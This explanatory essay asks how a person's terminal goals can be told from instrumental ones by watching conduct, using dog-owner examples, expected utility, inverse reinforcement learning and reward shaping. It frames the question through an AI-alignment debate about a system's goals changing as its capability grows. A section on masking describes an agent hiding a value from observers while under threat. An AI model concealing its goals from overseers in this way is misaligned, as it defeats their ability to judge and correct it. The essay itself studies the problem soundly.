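# Terminal goals and instrumental behaviour: what a person's conduct shows about what they value

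## What is a terminal goal, and why argue about someone who likes dogs?

A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something they want because they believe it will lead to something else they want. Some writers prefer "final", "ultimate" or "intrinsic" to "terminal", and philosophers often describe the same contrast as one between ends and means. A person's inner values are their terminal goals, as distinct from the conduct other people can see.

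A person's values are hard to infer from their conduct because very different goals can produce the same behaviour. Someone who feeds a dog, walks it and pays for its operations may want the dog to live well. Or they may want company in the evenings, the pleasure of being greeted at the door, or a reputation for kindness among the neighbours. The difference starts to matter when circumstances change, especially when the owner gains money, power or skill and no longer needs a dog to get what they wanted. If they then give the dog up, they may have stopped caring about it, or they may never have cared about it in the way their friends assumed.

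### Means and ends in everyday life

*Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives fun and delicious food as examples of terminal goals. Its example of an instrumental goal is making plastic, which people do because plastic is useful, not because they love making it. Money is an even plainer example, since it has no value once it stops getting us food, clothing or anything else.

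That last example comes from a tutorial by Norva Lo on the University of Hong Kong's philosophy site. *Intrinsic values* also notes that a person can want the same thing in both ways at once. Someone may want freedom because it makes for a happy life and also want it regardless of whether it does. So it can be a mistake to assume that a thing must be only a means or only an end for somebody.

Lo sets the reader an exercise about a man called John, who wants to visit Mary. He hopes to borrow her car for the weekend, not knowing that it is at the garage for repairs. Even if he knew, he would still want to go, because Mary has a dog he likes to play with, and the dog's company is one of the few things he wants for their own sake. Unfortunately the dog died last week. John's wish to visit is instrumental twice over, and both of the beliefs that hold it up are false. (Mary, opening the door, might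 easily suppose that he had come to see Mary.)

Instrumental goals generally depend on beliefs in this way. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, imagines someone who wants chocolate, knows that a supermarket has some, and therefore wants to drive there, to get into the car, and to have the car keys in a pocket. When the radio announces that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the person immediately stops wanting the keys or the drive. They still want chocolate, so they order a chocolate pizza from a pizza service.

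### Utility and expected utility

English uses the same verb for both kinds of goal, as in "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin", which makes them hard to tell apart. Yudkowsky first defines the two much as above, with instrumental values desirable only on condition of what we expect them to lead to, and terminal values desirable without that condition. He then finds a problem with this definition. If saving his sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would weep and withhold the penicillin. His wish for her to live therefore seems to depend on consequences, but it would be silly to conclude that he only wanted her alive as a means to something else.

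His way out is a very simple model of a decision, with four parts. There is a list of possible outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies) and a list of possible actions (give penicillin, don't). A utility function attaches a number to each outcome, here 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. Finally, a set of probabilities says how likely each outcome is, given each action. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, and without it 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all the outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

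EU(penicillin) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(no penicillin) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

The decider takes the action with the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The utility function represents terminal goals and doesn't include penicillin. The brother favours penicillin only because of the probabilities he assigns. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it cures pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, even though his utility function hadn't changed.

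The model also handles the black hole, because each outcome in it includes everything that happens. "She recovers and the Earth is gone" is a single outcome with its own low utility. So a terminal goal doesn't have to outweigh every other goal. A father who rehomes the family dog because his daughter can't breathe near it may still want the dog's welfare for its own sake, even though he cares more about his daughter being able to breathe.

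Yudkowsky applies the distinction to an old argument that everybody is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother who says she cares about her son really wants to believe that he is doing well, because the belief makes her happy. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must still have valued that choice above the others, because of the importance she attached to it. Yudkowsky objects that the philosopher has switched from utility to expected utility without noticing. The first claim was about which outcomes the mother wants, and her sacrifice counts against it, since a woman who cared only about her own states of mind would be unlikely to give up her life. The second claim is only that she chose the action she rated highest. That is true of anyone who chooses this way, whatever they want, so it can't show that her real goal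 was a feeling. She does have to imagine her son alive in order to choose, and the imagining happens in her head, but she is imagining her son rather than her own relief.

This model has no instrumental goals, because actions in it lead directly to outcomes. They reappear once we add the chain of causes. If some state B reliably leads to C, a person who wants C can save effort by planning how to reach B. Yudkowsky sees instrumental value as only this planning shortcut, which a sensible planner drops when B no longer leads to C. Getting into the car is usually a good step toward getting chocolate, but not if it means ripping the door off with a steam shovel.

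Adding up the value of every step in a plan can count the same good more than once. According to Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online reference work, terminal value usually belongs to a single event and doesn't depend on what happens later, while an event's instrumental value does. Suppose the chocolate is worth ten points and every step toward it is certain to work. The drive is then worth ten because it leads to the chocolate, getting into the car is worth ten because it leads to the drive, and having the keys is worth ten because they open the car. Adding the four figures gives forty points, but this counts the one helping of chocolate, the only good thing in the trip, four times.

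People who build formal models of learning and choice use their own terms for these ideas. A reward function assigns each state a number for how good it is in itself, and it is the formal counterpart of terminal goals. A value function measures how good a state is once we count everything we expect to follow from it. The name is misleading, because a value function mixes ends and means, so it does not show what a person values. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and it corresponds to conduct.

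A reader's comment on *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives an example of how reward differs from value. A creature cares only about eating. It has a meal in front of it, and the chance of each further meal is half the chance of the one before. If each meal is worth 1 in itself, the reward for this one is 1. The later meals add ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which comes to 1 more, so the value of eating now is 2. Half of that value is terminal and half is instrumental, but nobody could tell the two halves apart by watching the creature eat. A dog owner's neighbours are in a similar position. They can see the policy, which is that the owner gets up at seven, walks the dog round the park and takes it to the vet in March, but they have to guess the reward function.

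### How the dog example arose

The example of a dog lover whose goals are in doubt comes from an argument about artificial intelligence. In July 2022 Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), published a post reviewing other researchers' plans. He thought most of the plans failed to address what he called the "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities start to extend to many kinds of new situations but the good behaviour its makers trained into it does not. He compared this to humans, who "wandered off and invented birth control" although natural selection had shaped them to leave descendants.

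Quintin Pope objected in the comments that evolution was the wrong comparison. Natural selection shaped people's goals only indirectly, through how human brains learn and what they find rewarding, and each person's goals then grow out of that person's own life. Pope preferred to look at individuals, because there are billions of them and the species evolved only once. He thought that people's considered values have a good deal in common with what they have found rewarding so far, so a person who grew up with dogs and was affectionate towards them probably doesn't want a future without any. He also thought that a human whose outward behaviour suggests they like dogs would not be at all likely to erase dogs from existence, even if given very strong capabilities to influence the future. He allowed that a good deal might depend on which human one picked.

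Another commenter agreed that inner values tend to survive an increase in capability, but took "inner values" to mean terminal goals, and denied that the happiness of dogs is a terminal goal for most people. The commenter expected that, under enough pressure to get the best result available, the supposed dog lover would abandon the dogs and pursue the person's true terminal goal. On this view, that would show that we had been wrong about what the person valued all along, rather than that power had changed it.

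Both expect a person's deepest goals to stay the same as the person grows more powerful. They disagree only about whether kindness to dogs is good evidence that dogs' welfare is one of those goals. The question mattered to people thinking about AI because developers see how a system behaves while it is weak and have to guess from that behaviour what it will pursue once it is strong.

### Four goals behind the same kindness

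The commenter did not say what the dog lover's true goal might be. At least four candidates are plausible, and each of them could produce a kind and reliable owner:

- (A) The dog's own life and welfare. The owner wants the dog alive and well, and would want that even if the dog lived with somebody else.
- (B) Company. The owner wants another creature about the house, and a healthy dog is better company than a sick one.
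- (C) A pleasant feeling. The owner wants the warmth of stroking the dog or of being needed by it, and would feel wretched if it suffered.
- (D) The good opinion of others. The owner wants to pass for a decent person, and people think badly of anyone who neglects a dog.

In B, C and D the dog's welfare is an instrumental goal. The owner can still be sincere and the care wholehearted. A person can want an instrumental thing intensely and for a lifetime, as most people want money. But the owner's wish for the dog to do well depends on believing that this dog is a good way to get the company, the feeling or the reputation. If the owner stops believing that, the wish loses its basis.

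*Against Dog Ownership* (Lakeman, 2020) illustrates how hard the candidate goals are to tell apart in practice. Lakeman fed and watered a dog, took her outside, and was her only source of stimulation. The dog followed her owner everywhere, and though she slept most of the day, she would stir and look up hopefully at any noise from the couch. Someone with goal A would feed and walk a dog, but so would someone who wanted a companion in the house, or who wanted that hopeful look, which some people would do a great deal for. Lakeman recalls a scene in the film *Meet the Parents* in which a man says he prefers dogs because they come wagging their tails, and another man asks whether he needs the assurance. The joke works because B and C so readily explain what looks like A.

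A and C are the pair people most often confuse. In the terms of Yudkowsky's model, an owner with goal A ranks futures by how the dog fares in them. An owner with only goal C ranks them by their own state of mind, and wouldn't care whether the dog was thriving or they only believed it was, if both were equally pleasant. Ordinary talk blurs the difference, because "it makes me happy to see her well" fits both goals. *What are Emotions?* observes that people feel a need to justify their terminal goals, and seem able to do so only by bringing in an emotion. Its author wants to make kinetic sculptures, and says this is not for a feeling of accomplishment or anyone's approval: "I just want it." If that is right, the author wants the sculptures much as an A owner wants the dog's welfare, and C and D are false accounts of the motive. But this is one person's word, and people are not reliable authorities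 on what they value. Yudkowsky thinks we don't know what our values are or where they came from, and can find out only by error-prone investigation.

An owner can have more than one of these four motives at once. As with freedom in the HKU tutorial, an owner can want the dog to be well for its own sake and also because a well dog is good company. Most real owners presumably have mixed motives, so the question is how much of their kindness would remain if they could get the company, the feeling and the reputation elsewhere.

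### Two readings of a change

Suppose an owner treats a dog well for six years, then inherits a fortune, fills the house with friends, and sends the dog to a shelter. The owner's capability, meaning how much they can bring about through money, power, knowledge or skill, has increased, and their conduct has changed with it.

On the misidentification reading, the owner's terminal goals have not changed, and observers were wrong about what they were. The owner wanted company, which is goal B. A dog was the best company the owner could get on a small income, and now the owner can get better company. The reward function is the same, but the owner's options have changed, and so the policy has changed too.

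On the value-change reading, the owner's terminal goals have changed. The owner did want the dog to live well for its own sake (goal A), but stopped wanting this over the months of money and parties. The friends who had called the owner a dog lover were right at the time. The reward function has changed, and the policy has changed as a result.

Both readings assume that people have terminal goals, which one of Yudkowsky's readers doubted in the comments under his post. Some changes of conduct also fit neither reading. If the newly rich owner had sent the dog to live on a farm because it was miserable in a flat and the owner could at last afford something better for it, goal A would have been the right description both before and after. The neighbours, who notice only that the dog has gone, might well conclude the opposite.

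## Why does conduct alone not reveal the goal behind it?

A person's conduct depends on what they believe as well as what they want, and an observer sees neither directly. In the 1950s, philosophers used this point to argue against behaviourism, the view that talk about minds is really talk about what people do or would do. For a behaviourist, believing that it will rain might amount to a tendency to carry an umbrella and bring in the washing. Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), and Peter Geach, in *Mental Acts* (1957), replied that a belief alone doesn't determine how someone will behave. Someone who expects rain but enjoys getting wet will leave the umbrella at home. The same is true of the wish to stay dry, since it leads people to take an umbrella only if they expect rain and think umbrellas work.

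An observer can keep almost any guess about what a person wants by changing the guess about what that person believes. Suppose a man walks his dog for an hour every morning. He may want the dog to live a long time and believe that exercise will help. Or he may want to be rid of the dog and believe that long walks shorten dogs' lives. The second explanation is far-fetched only because we already have a good idea of what people believe about dogs and exercise, which we didn't learn by watching him walk.

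*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives a small example in which a false belief looks like a strange goal. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and has to choose between two short routes across a grid. The route to the left takes 1 unit of time and the other takes 2. Someone who thinks that left is a dead end will pick the longer route, while someone who thinks the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will pick the left one. Both want only the treasure. But if the grid does not wrap round, an observer who assumes that everybody knows this will conclude that the second person values something on the left.

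Conduct can mislead an observer even when the person's beliefs are true. Marklund and Van Roy mention a chess player who often tries to capture the opponent's queen. The player only wants to win, and takes queens because that usually helps.

### Revealed preference

Economists had already tried to avoid the problem by leaving mental states out of their explanations. In 1938 Paul Samuelson objected to explaining people's purchases by their utility, which nobody could observe, and proposed starting from the purchases themselves. If a woman buys a sack of dog food when she could have spent the same money on an evening at the cinema, she has shown that she prefers the dog food. The only requirement is that she be consistent and not choose the cinema on another day when she could afford either. Samuelson later called this "revealed preference".

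Assuming that people do what best serves their goals works well enough for predicting how much dog food a town will buy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept this assumption as an often reasonable approximation but warn against taking it too far. A person who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

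Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that people sometimes choose against their own preferences, out of manners or principle. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is indignant when he takes the large apple. The first boy says he would have taken the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. If the first boy had chosen, he would have taken the small apple out of manners, even though he plainly preferred the large one.

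Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, has argued that choices show preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. For example, Romeo poisons himself beside Juliet because he thinks she is dead, when she is only drugged and will soon wake up. If we ignored his belief, we would conclude that he would rather die than live with her. A defender of revealed preference can answer that choices reveal preferences among the options as the chooser sees them, and that Romeo preferred death to life without Juliet. That seems right, but it relies on the beliefs that Samuelson had hoped to do without.

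Even if we know what a woman buying dog food believes, we can't tell from her purchase what her goal is. She may believe, correctly, that the food will keep her dog healthy, and want that either for the dog's sake or for its company.

### Concealment

Some people act in ways meant to mislead others about what they value. An example from the 2022 debate is a gay man in a place hostile to gay people, who presents himself as heterosexual until he can leave. He wants to share his life with a man, but he also wants to stay safe, because safety is a means to nearly everything else he wants, including leaving. So for years he does much the same things as his heterosexual neighbours. Perhaps he takes a woman to his cousin's wedding and complains at work about being single.

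This is masking, in which an instrumental goal leads a person to act as though they did not have one of their terminal goals. Watching him for another ten years in the same town would only add evidence for the wrong conclusion, because the danger is there every day. Unlike the man with odd ideas about exercise, he chooses his conduct partly for its effect on people trying to interpret it. They are most likely to be wrong about him where the threat is greatest, because he has the most reason to be careful there.

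Here observers overlook a value he has, rather than crediting him with one he lacks, as they might with the dog owner. So if someone never does something, it is risky to conclude that they don't want to. They may want to very much but be unable, for now, to give up what it would require.

### Different rewards for the same conduct

In all these cases the observer lacks some piece of information, such as a belief or a threat. Computer scientists have asked what an observer could infer with all of this information. Their observer knows how the world works, knows that the person being watched knows this too, has seen what the person does in every situation, and can assume that the person always chooses the best available action. The observer then tries to infer the person's reward function, which represents what they value, from their policy, which is what they do in each situation. This is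 called inverse reinforcement learning.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that if the reward is the same whatever happens, every policy is optimal. Suppose a person receives a reward of 1 each day regardless of what they do, and each day's delay multiplies the worth of a reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), of 0.9. Every possible life is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10, so no choice is better than any other. Any conduct, including twelve years of dog walking, is therefore consistent with the person caring about nothing.

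In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss a proposal by MacDermott and colleagues that a mouse has the goal of getting cheese to the extent that "it is trying to get cheese" predicts its movements well. They then imagine removing the cheese from the maze. Every route is now equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so an observer can't tell random wandering from an ideal search. The same is true if the maze contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns.

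Total indifference is an implausible account of a dog owner. Early methods of inverse reinforcement learning ruled it out by looking for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, because under a constant reward that margin is zero. A harder problem arises when two quite different reward functions both give a person good reason to do the same thing.

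Suppose Anna and Ben are each at home with the evening ahead. Each can watch television, which is worth 5 to either of them and ends the day, or go to the dog, which leads to company. A reward that comes one step later counts for 0.9 as much. Besides television, Anna values only being with the dog, which is worth 9 to her, while Ben values only company, which is worth 10 to him.

Anna: going to the dog = 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9

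Ben: going to the dog = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Both of them go to the dog every day because 9 is more than 5. The margin over television is 4 for both, so looking for the widest margin doesn't distinguish them.

There is a general recipe behind this, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell published in 1999. Give every state a number, Φ (phi), chosen however you like. Then, for each step from a state s to the next state s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. They proved that this addition, called a shaping term, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. To get from Ben's rewards to Anna's, set Φ(dog) = 10 and Φ = 0 everywhere else:

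| Step | Ben's reward | Shaping term | Total (Anna's reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to dog | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Dog to company | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Home to television | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 5 |

The shaping term works like a loan. Ben gets 9 on reaching the dog and pays back 10 one step later, and since 10 one step later is worth 9 now, he comes out even. The same thing happens on longer paths. If a person passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the shaping terms add up to

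[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with a term in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with a term in the third, and so on. Discounting shrinks the last remaining term towards zero, and if the path ends, we set Φ to 0 at its end point. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. It depends on where the person starts, not on what they do, so it changes the value of every plan by the same amount and the best plan stays the best.

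Φ(dog) is 10 because being with the dog is worth exactly 10 to Ben, given that company comes next. This is the dog's instrumental value to him, which belongs in his value function. The shaping term moves it into the reward function, where it looks terminal.

Ng, Harada and Russell wanted to let someone training a machine add rewards for making progress, so that it learns faster, without changing which behaviour is best in the end. But this freedom makes it harder to infer goals from conduct, because Φ can be anything, and each choice of Φ gives another reward function that fits the same conduct. Some differences between reward functions are harmless. Doubling all the rewards, for instance, doesn't change which futures a person prefers, but replacing company with a dog as the goal does.

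There are also more possible goals than Anna's and Ben's. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse is after this particular cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and whether it would still set out for cheese that it could only eat later. Similarly, Anna may want this dog to be well, she may want the same for any dog she lives with, or she may want to look after something. Each detail we add to the description of a goal gives a different goal, which often leads to the same conduct.

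Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a good fit shows only how well a model suits the thing it models. I think their examples support a weaker conclusion, at least for people. Two goals can lead to the same conduct in some circumstances and different conduct in others, which suggests that having one differs from having the other.

### People who plan badly

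Anna and Ben always choose what is best by their own standards. Real people forget things, put them off and act on impulse, and an observer who allows for this has to work out how a person plans as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including that person's biases. Consider a man who watches television every evening while his dog waits by the door. He may prefer television, or he may love the dog but struggle to get off the sofa.

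A similar question about parents came up in the comments on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (So8res, 2022), another of Nate Soares's posts. Shoshannah Tekofsky argued that some people do aim at genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of their genes in later generations. She knew people who made all their major life decisions around the quality and quantity of their offspring. Rob Bensinger asked whether making children happier and wealthier is the way to get the most descendants, given that wealthier countries tend to have lower birth rates. Tekofsky answered that parents might overestimate the payoff, but that this would only make them bad optimizers. So a couple with two well-loved children may want them to flourish and be good at achieving that, or may want as many descendants as possible and be bad at it.

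Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any conduct and any reward function, there is some planner that leads from one to the other. Their proof uses a planner that produces the same conduct whatever the reward function is. So until we assume something about how a person plans, even a complete record of their conduct doesn't rule out any goal. Watching someone in more situations can separate the goals of a perfect planner, but it won't necessarily help when we don't know how the person plans.

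The obvious reply is that we should prefer the simplest account. Scientists do this all the time, since any set of data fits endless silly theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account, and they find that some of the shortest accounts are absurd. For an owner who gets up at seven and walks the dog, these include:

- The owner wants nothing at all, and just carries out this routine.
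- The owner wants, at each moment, to do precisely what they are doing.
- The owner wants, at each moment, to do anything except what they are doing, and gets it wrong every time.

Any account that fits must contain enough information to generate the owner's conduct. These three contain little more than that, so no other account can be much shorter. We can't even use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we put a minus sign in front of both Ben's reward function and his planner, we get a man who dreads company and reliably picks whatever is worst for him. He also goes to the dog every day, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.

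The accounts we would believe are probably longer, because they have to specify how a person goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of somebody's planning would have to include that kind of detail. This part of the case is less secure than the rest, because Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative arguments, and because all comparisons of length depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

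Asking people what they want often helps, but answering a question is also conduct, and we need some view of how people's answers relate to their goals before we can use them. The gay man in the hostile town has good reason to lie. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even people with no reason to lie give different accounts of their values depending on the order of the questions.

They compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is" without further assumptions. The comparison is a bit loose, because what a person wants is a fact about that person, whether or not they ought to want it. But both cases do require further assumptions.

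### What modest assumptions restore, and what they cost

People regularly guess what others want, and they often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation. These assumptions, which they call normative, include views about which goals are likely and what counts as a roughly sensible way of pursuing them.

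Quintin Pope argued that nobody can have genetic fitness as a goal without having the concept of it, and that our distant ancestors lacked the concept. If he is right, they didn't have that goal, however many children they raised. James Payor disagreed about the ancestors. He thought they had some sense of having many descendants or a powerful family. Counting their children wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is about which goals they were capable of having.

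The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality, which means that people make mistakes but make serious ones less often. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of the action's value. Going to the dog is worth 9 to Ben and television is worth 5, so he is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to choose the dog, and he goes on about 98 days in 100. Somebody who cared about nothing would split the days evenly. A man who dreaded company as much as Ben likes it would value going to the dog at −9, which is 14 less than television, so he would go about once in 1.2 million days. A week of watching Ben would therefore almost rule out that he dreads company.

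Noisy rationality is a fairly mild assumption that rules out most of the absurd accounts and gives an estimate of how much more a person values one option than another. But it treats mistakes as random, and many people make the same mistake repeatedly. If someone procrastinates every night, the assumption leads us to read the habit as a preference. We would conclude that a man who loves his dog but can't get off the sofa loves television, and we would become more confident of this the longer we watched him.

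Owain Evans and colleagues tried to deal with this by building biases into the model, such as short-sighted planning and a tendency to overweight immediate rewards, and then inferring people's biases and preferences together. This method can correctly infer what the man on the sofa wants, provided that his actual weakness is among those the observer included. If it isn't, the observer can end up confident and wrong, which may do more harm than admitting ignorance.

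Marklund and Van Roy relax a different assumption by allowing people to have false beliefs. In their method, people compare two short sequences of events and choose the one they prefer. The model scores each sequence by adding its rewards to the person's own estimate of what will follow, even if that estimate is wrong. If someone thinks the treasure grid wraps round, the model assigns the left edge no reward of its own but a high estimate of what comes next, so the false belief no longer looks like a strange goal. The model likewise treats the chess player's fondness for capturing queens as a belief about how games are won.

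Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers a reward function that ranks whole futures as the person does, provided two assumptions hold. The first is that some reward function captures the person's preferences. The second is that the person judges every sequence with the same expectations about how things will continue, and that under those expectations the starting point makes no lasting difference.

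The method also needs comparisons that people rarely make, between sequences that start in different places. If two sequences start in the same place, adding a shaping term to the rewards (with γ set to 1) and subtracting Φ from the estimates of what follows leaves every comparison unchanged. Anna and Ben start from home every day, so their choices don't give us the comparisons we need. Assuming they are noisily rational doesn't help us tell them apart either, because going to the dog is worth 9 to both and each of them does it on about 98 days in 100. To find out which of them wants the dog, we would have to see what they do when company is available without it.

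## Which observations can tell an end from a means?

We can test whether someone wants a thing for its own sake by changing what it leads to, without changing the thing itself, and seeing whether they still want it. The earthquake in Yudkowsky's example was a test of this kind, and the wish for the car keys disappeared. If someone still wants a thing when it no longer leads to anything it was supposed to, they probably want it for its own sake.

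A change in circumstances can show what a person values only if the person knows about it. Suppose John wants to visit Mary to see her dog, and still wants to visit after the dog dies because he hasn't heard the news. An observer who didn't realise this might take it as proof that he likes Mary. The person's goals also have to stay the same during the test, and some tests may change them, as when paying people for a hobby weakens their interest in it. This is a problem in the case of the owner who inherits a fortune and gives up the dog, because the dispute is about whether that owner's goals stayed the same. A change that takes an afternoon is safer evidence than one that takes years, because the person's goals have less time to shift.

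### Four tests for a dog owner

Suppose a dog has to move permanently to a farm three hundred miles away, where it needs medicine that its former owner could secretly pay for. The dog can no longer keep the owner company, and a secret payment does nothing for the owner's reputation. An owner who wanted the dog's own welfare (goal A) will pay, while one who wanted only company (B) or the good opinion of others (D) won't. An owner who wanted a pleasant feeling (C) may well pay too, because thinking about a sick dog is unpleasant. Goal C is harder to separate from goal A, though experimenters who study helping have tried to do so by giving people an easy way to escape the sight of suffering.

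Another test is to satisfy the further end first. Suppose the house fills up with friends who will stay whatever happens to the dog. If the owner kept the dog for company, the owner now has little reason to get up at seven and walk it round the park.

We can also offer the owner an easier route to the further end. For goal C, this might be a drug that gives the same warm feeling as the dog does and removes all worry about the dog. In return, the owner must give the dog to whoever will take it. An owner who wants only the feeling should accept. The best-known version of this offer is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Nozick expected most of us to refuse, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we had done them. But some of the reluctance may come from attachment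 to the life we already have. When Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, nearly half wanted to stay in it.

Finally, we can remove the audience. Plato's *Republic* does this with a ring that makes its wearer invisible. For a dog owner, the equivalent would be a house without neighbours. Removing the audience is harder in practice, because the vet and anyone running the experiment are also part of it.

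Here is what each test predicts for an owner who has only one of the four goals:

| Test | A: the dog's welfare | B: company | C: a pleasant feeling | D: good opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog moves away and the owner can secretly pay for its medicine | Pays | Doesn't pay | May pay, to avoid worrying | Doesn't pay |
| Friends fill the house whatever the owner does | Care continues | Care lapses | Care continues | Care continues |
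| A drug replaces the feeling if the owner gives up the dog | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Nobody else ever sees the dog | Care continues | Care continues | Care continues | Care lapses |

No single row separates A from all the others. We arrive at A by ruling out B, C and D, so a goal nobody has thought of could still be the right answer. For example, an owner who is kind to animals because they believe God rewards it would pass all four tests, since they believe God is always watching.

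### Mixed motives and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the test of satisfying the end first to define intention. Roughly, a person acts in order to bring about an outcome if some other action would be just as good for them were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway. A man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is only a side effect.

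This test distinguishes the results a person acts for from side effects, but it doesn't distinguish ends from means. Alice intends her plants to grow, but she may want that only for the tomatoes. To find out, we would have to repeat the test, this time guaranteeing her the tomatoes.

Mixed motives cause more trouble. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get the tax deduction, though no single motive would be enough. Suppose each is worth 3 to her and the money is worth 5. She gives, because the total of 9 is more than 5. If she gets the tax deduction whether or not she gives, giving still gains her 6, so she still gives. The same happens if we guarantee only her friends' admiration. Someone who tested these two motives one at a time would conclude that neither matters. But if we guarantee both, giving gains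 her only the help to others, which is worth 3, so she keeps the money.

The definition therefore applies to sets of outcomes. She intends an outcome if it belongs to one of the smallest sets that would make her stop if we guaranteed everything in the set. Here any two of the three benefits form such a set, so she intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend it, because it isn't in any of these sets.

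The donor does want to help people, but not at that price. Similarly, an owner who gives up the dog after finding company and admiration elsewhere may still care about it for its own sake, but not enough to justify its upkeep. So it helps to vary how much is asked of the owner as well. If the owner won't even make a phone call to find the dog a decent home, goal A looks much less likely.

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2025) proposes a marker that we can observe without changing anything. Someone whose only goal is to bake a cake doesn't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. Someone who bakes the same cake in a restaurant has to leave the oven working and some eggs for the omelettes, because the cake is one of several jobs that all serve the restaurant. So we can expect people pursuing a subgoal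 to avoid spoiling the other subgoals.

In people, care to protect other things is only weak evidence that the dog is a means, because nearly everybody has several terminal goals. An owner who loves the dog for its own sake will still take care not to lose a job or a marriage over it. Recklessness is stronger evidence that the dog is an end. An owner who falls out with every friend they have over the dog, for example, probably isn't keeping it for company.

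### A direct route for Anna and Ben

Anna and Ben both go to the dog almost every evening, Anna for the dog and Ben for the company that follows. Suppose a friend moves in next door, so that each of them can now go straight from home to company. Their rewards are the same as before:

| Option | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Dog first, then company | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Straight to company | 0 | 10 |
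| Television | 5 | 5 |

Ben goes next door, because 10 is more than 9. Anna stays with the dog, because 9 is more than 0, and she would rather watch television than visit the friend. If they always choose what is best for them, we can tell them apart by observing a single evening.

If they make mistakes in the way that noisy rationality assumes, Ben goes next door on about 73 evenings in 100 and to the dog on about 27, while Anna goes next door on about one evening in 8,000. So one evening next door is very strong evidence for Ben's goal. An evening with the dog is much weaker evidence for Anna's goal, because she is only 3.7 times as likely as Ben to spend it that way, though ten such evenings in a row would be convincing.

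The new route has to be good enough to tempt Ben. If the friend's company were worth only 8, Ben would stay with the dog and behave just like Anna. A real owner who turns down a lodger may likewise want only company and think the dog provides it better.

The table also assumes that company is worth the same to a person however they come by it. Without this assumption, we could equally describe Ben as valuing the dog at 9, company reached through the dog at 0, and company next door at 10, because a man with those values would make exactly the same choices. (This is the shaping term again, with Φ(dog) = 10.) The assumption seems reasonable for Ben, but some people enjoy company only when they feel they have earned it.

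A change in patience would also distinguish Anna from Ben, without the friend next door. Suppose a reward that comes one step later is now worth only 0.4 times as much to each of them. The dog is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to Ben, so he watches television. It is still worth 9 to Anna, because her reward comes as soon as she reaches the dog.

### How many situations would be enough?

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an experimenter who can decide where every action leads and see what a person would do in every state. The experimenter first makes it possible to stay in any state forever. A person who stays reaches no other state, so only that state's own reward can make staying attractive.

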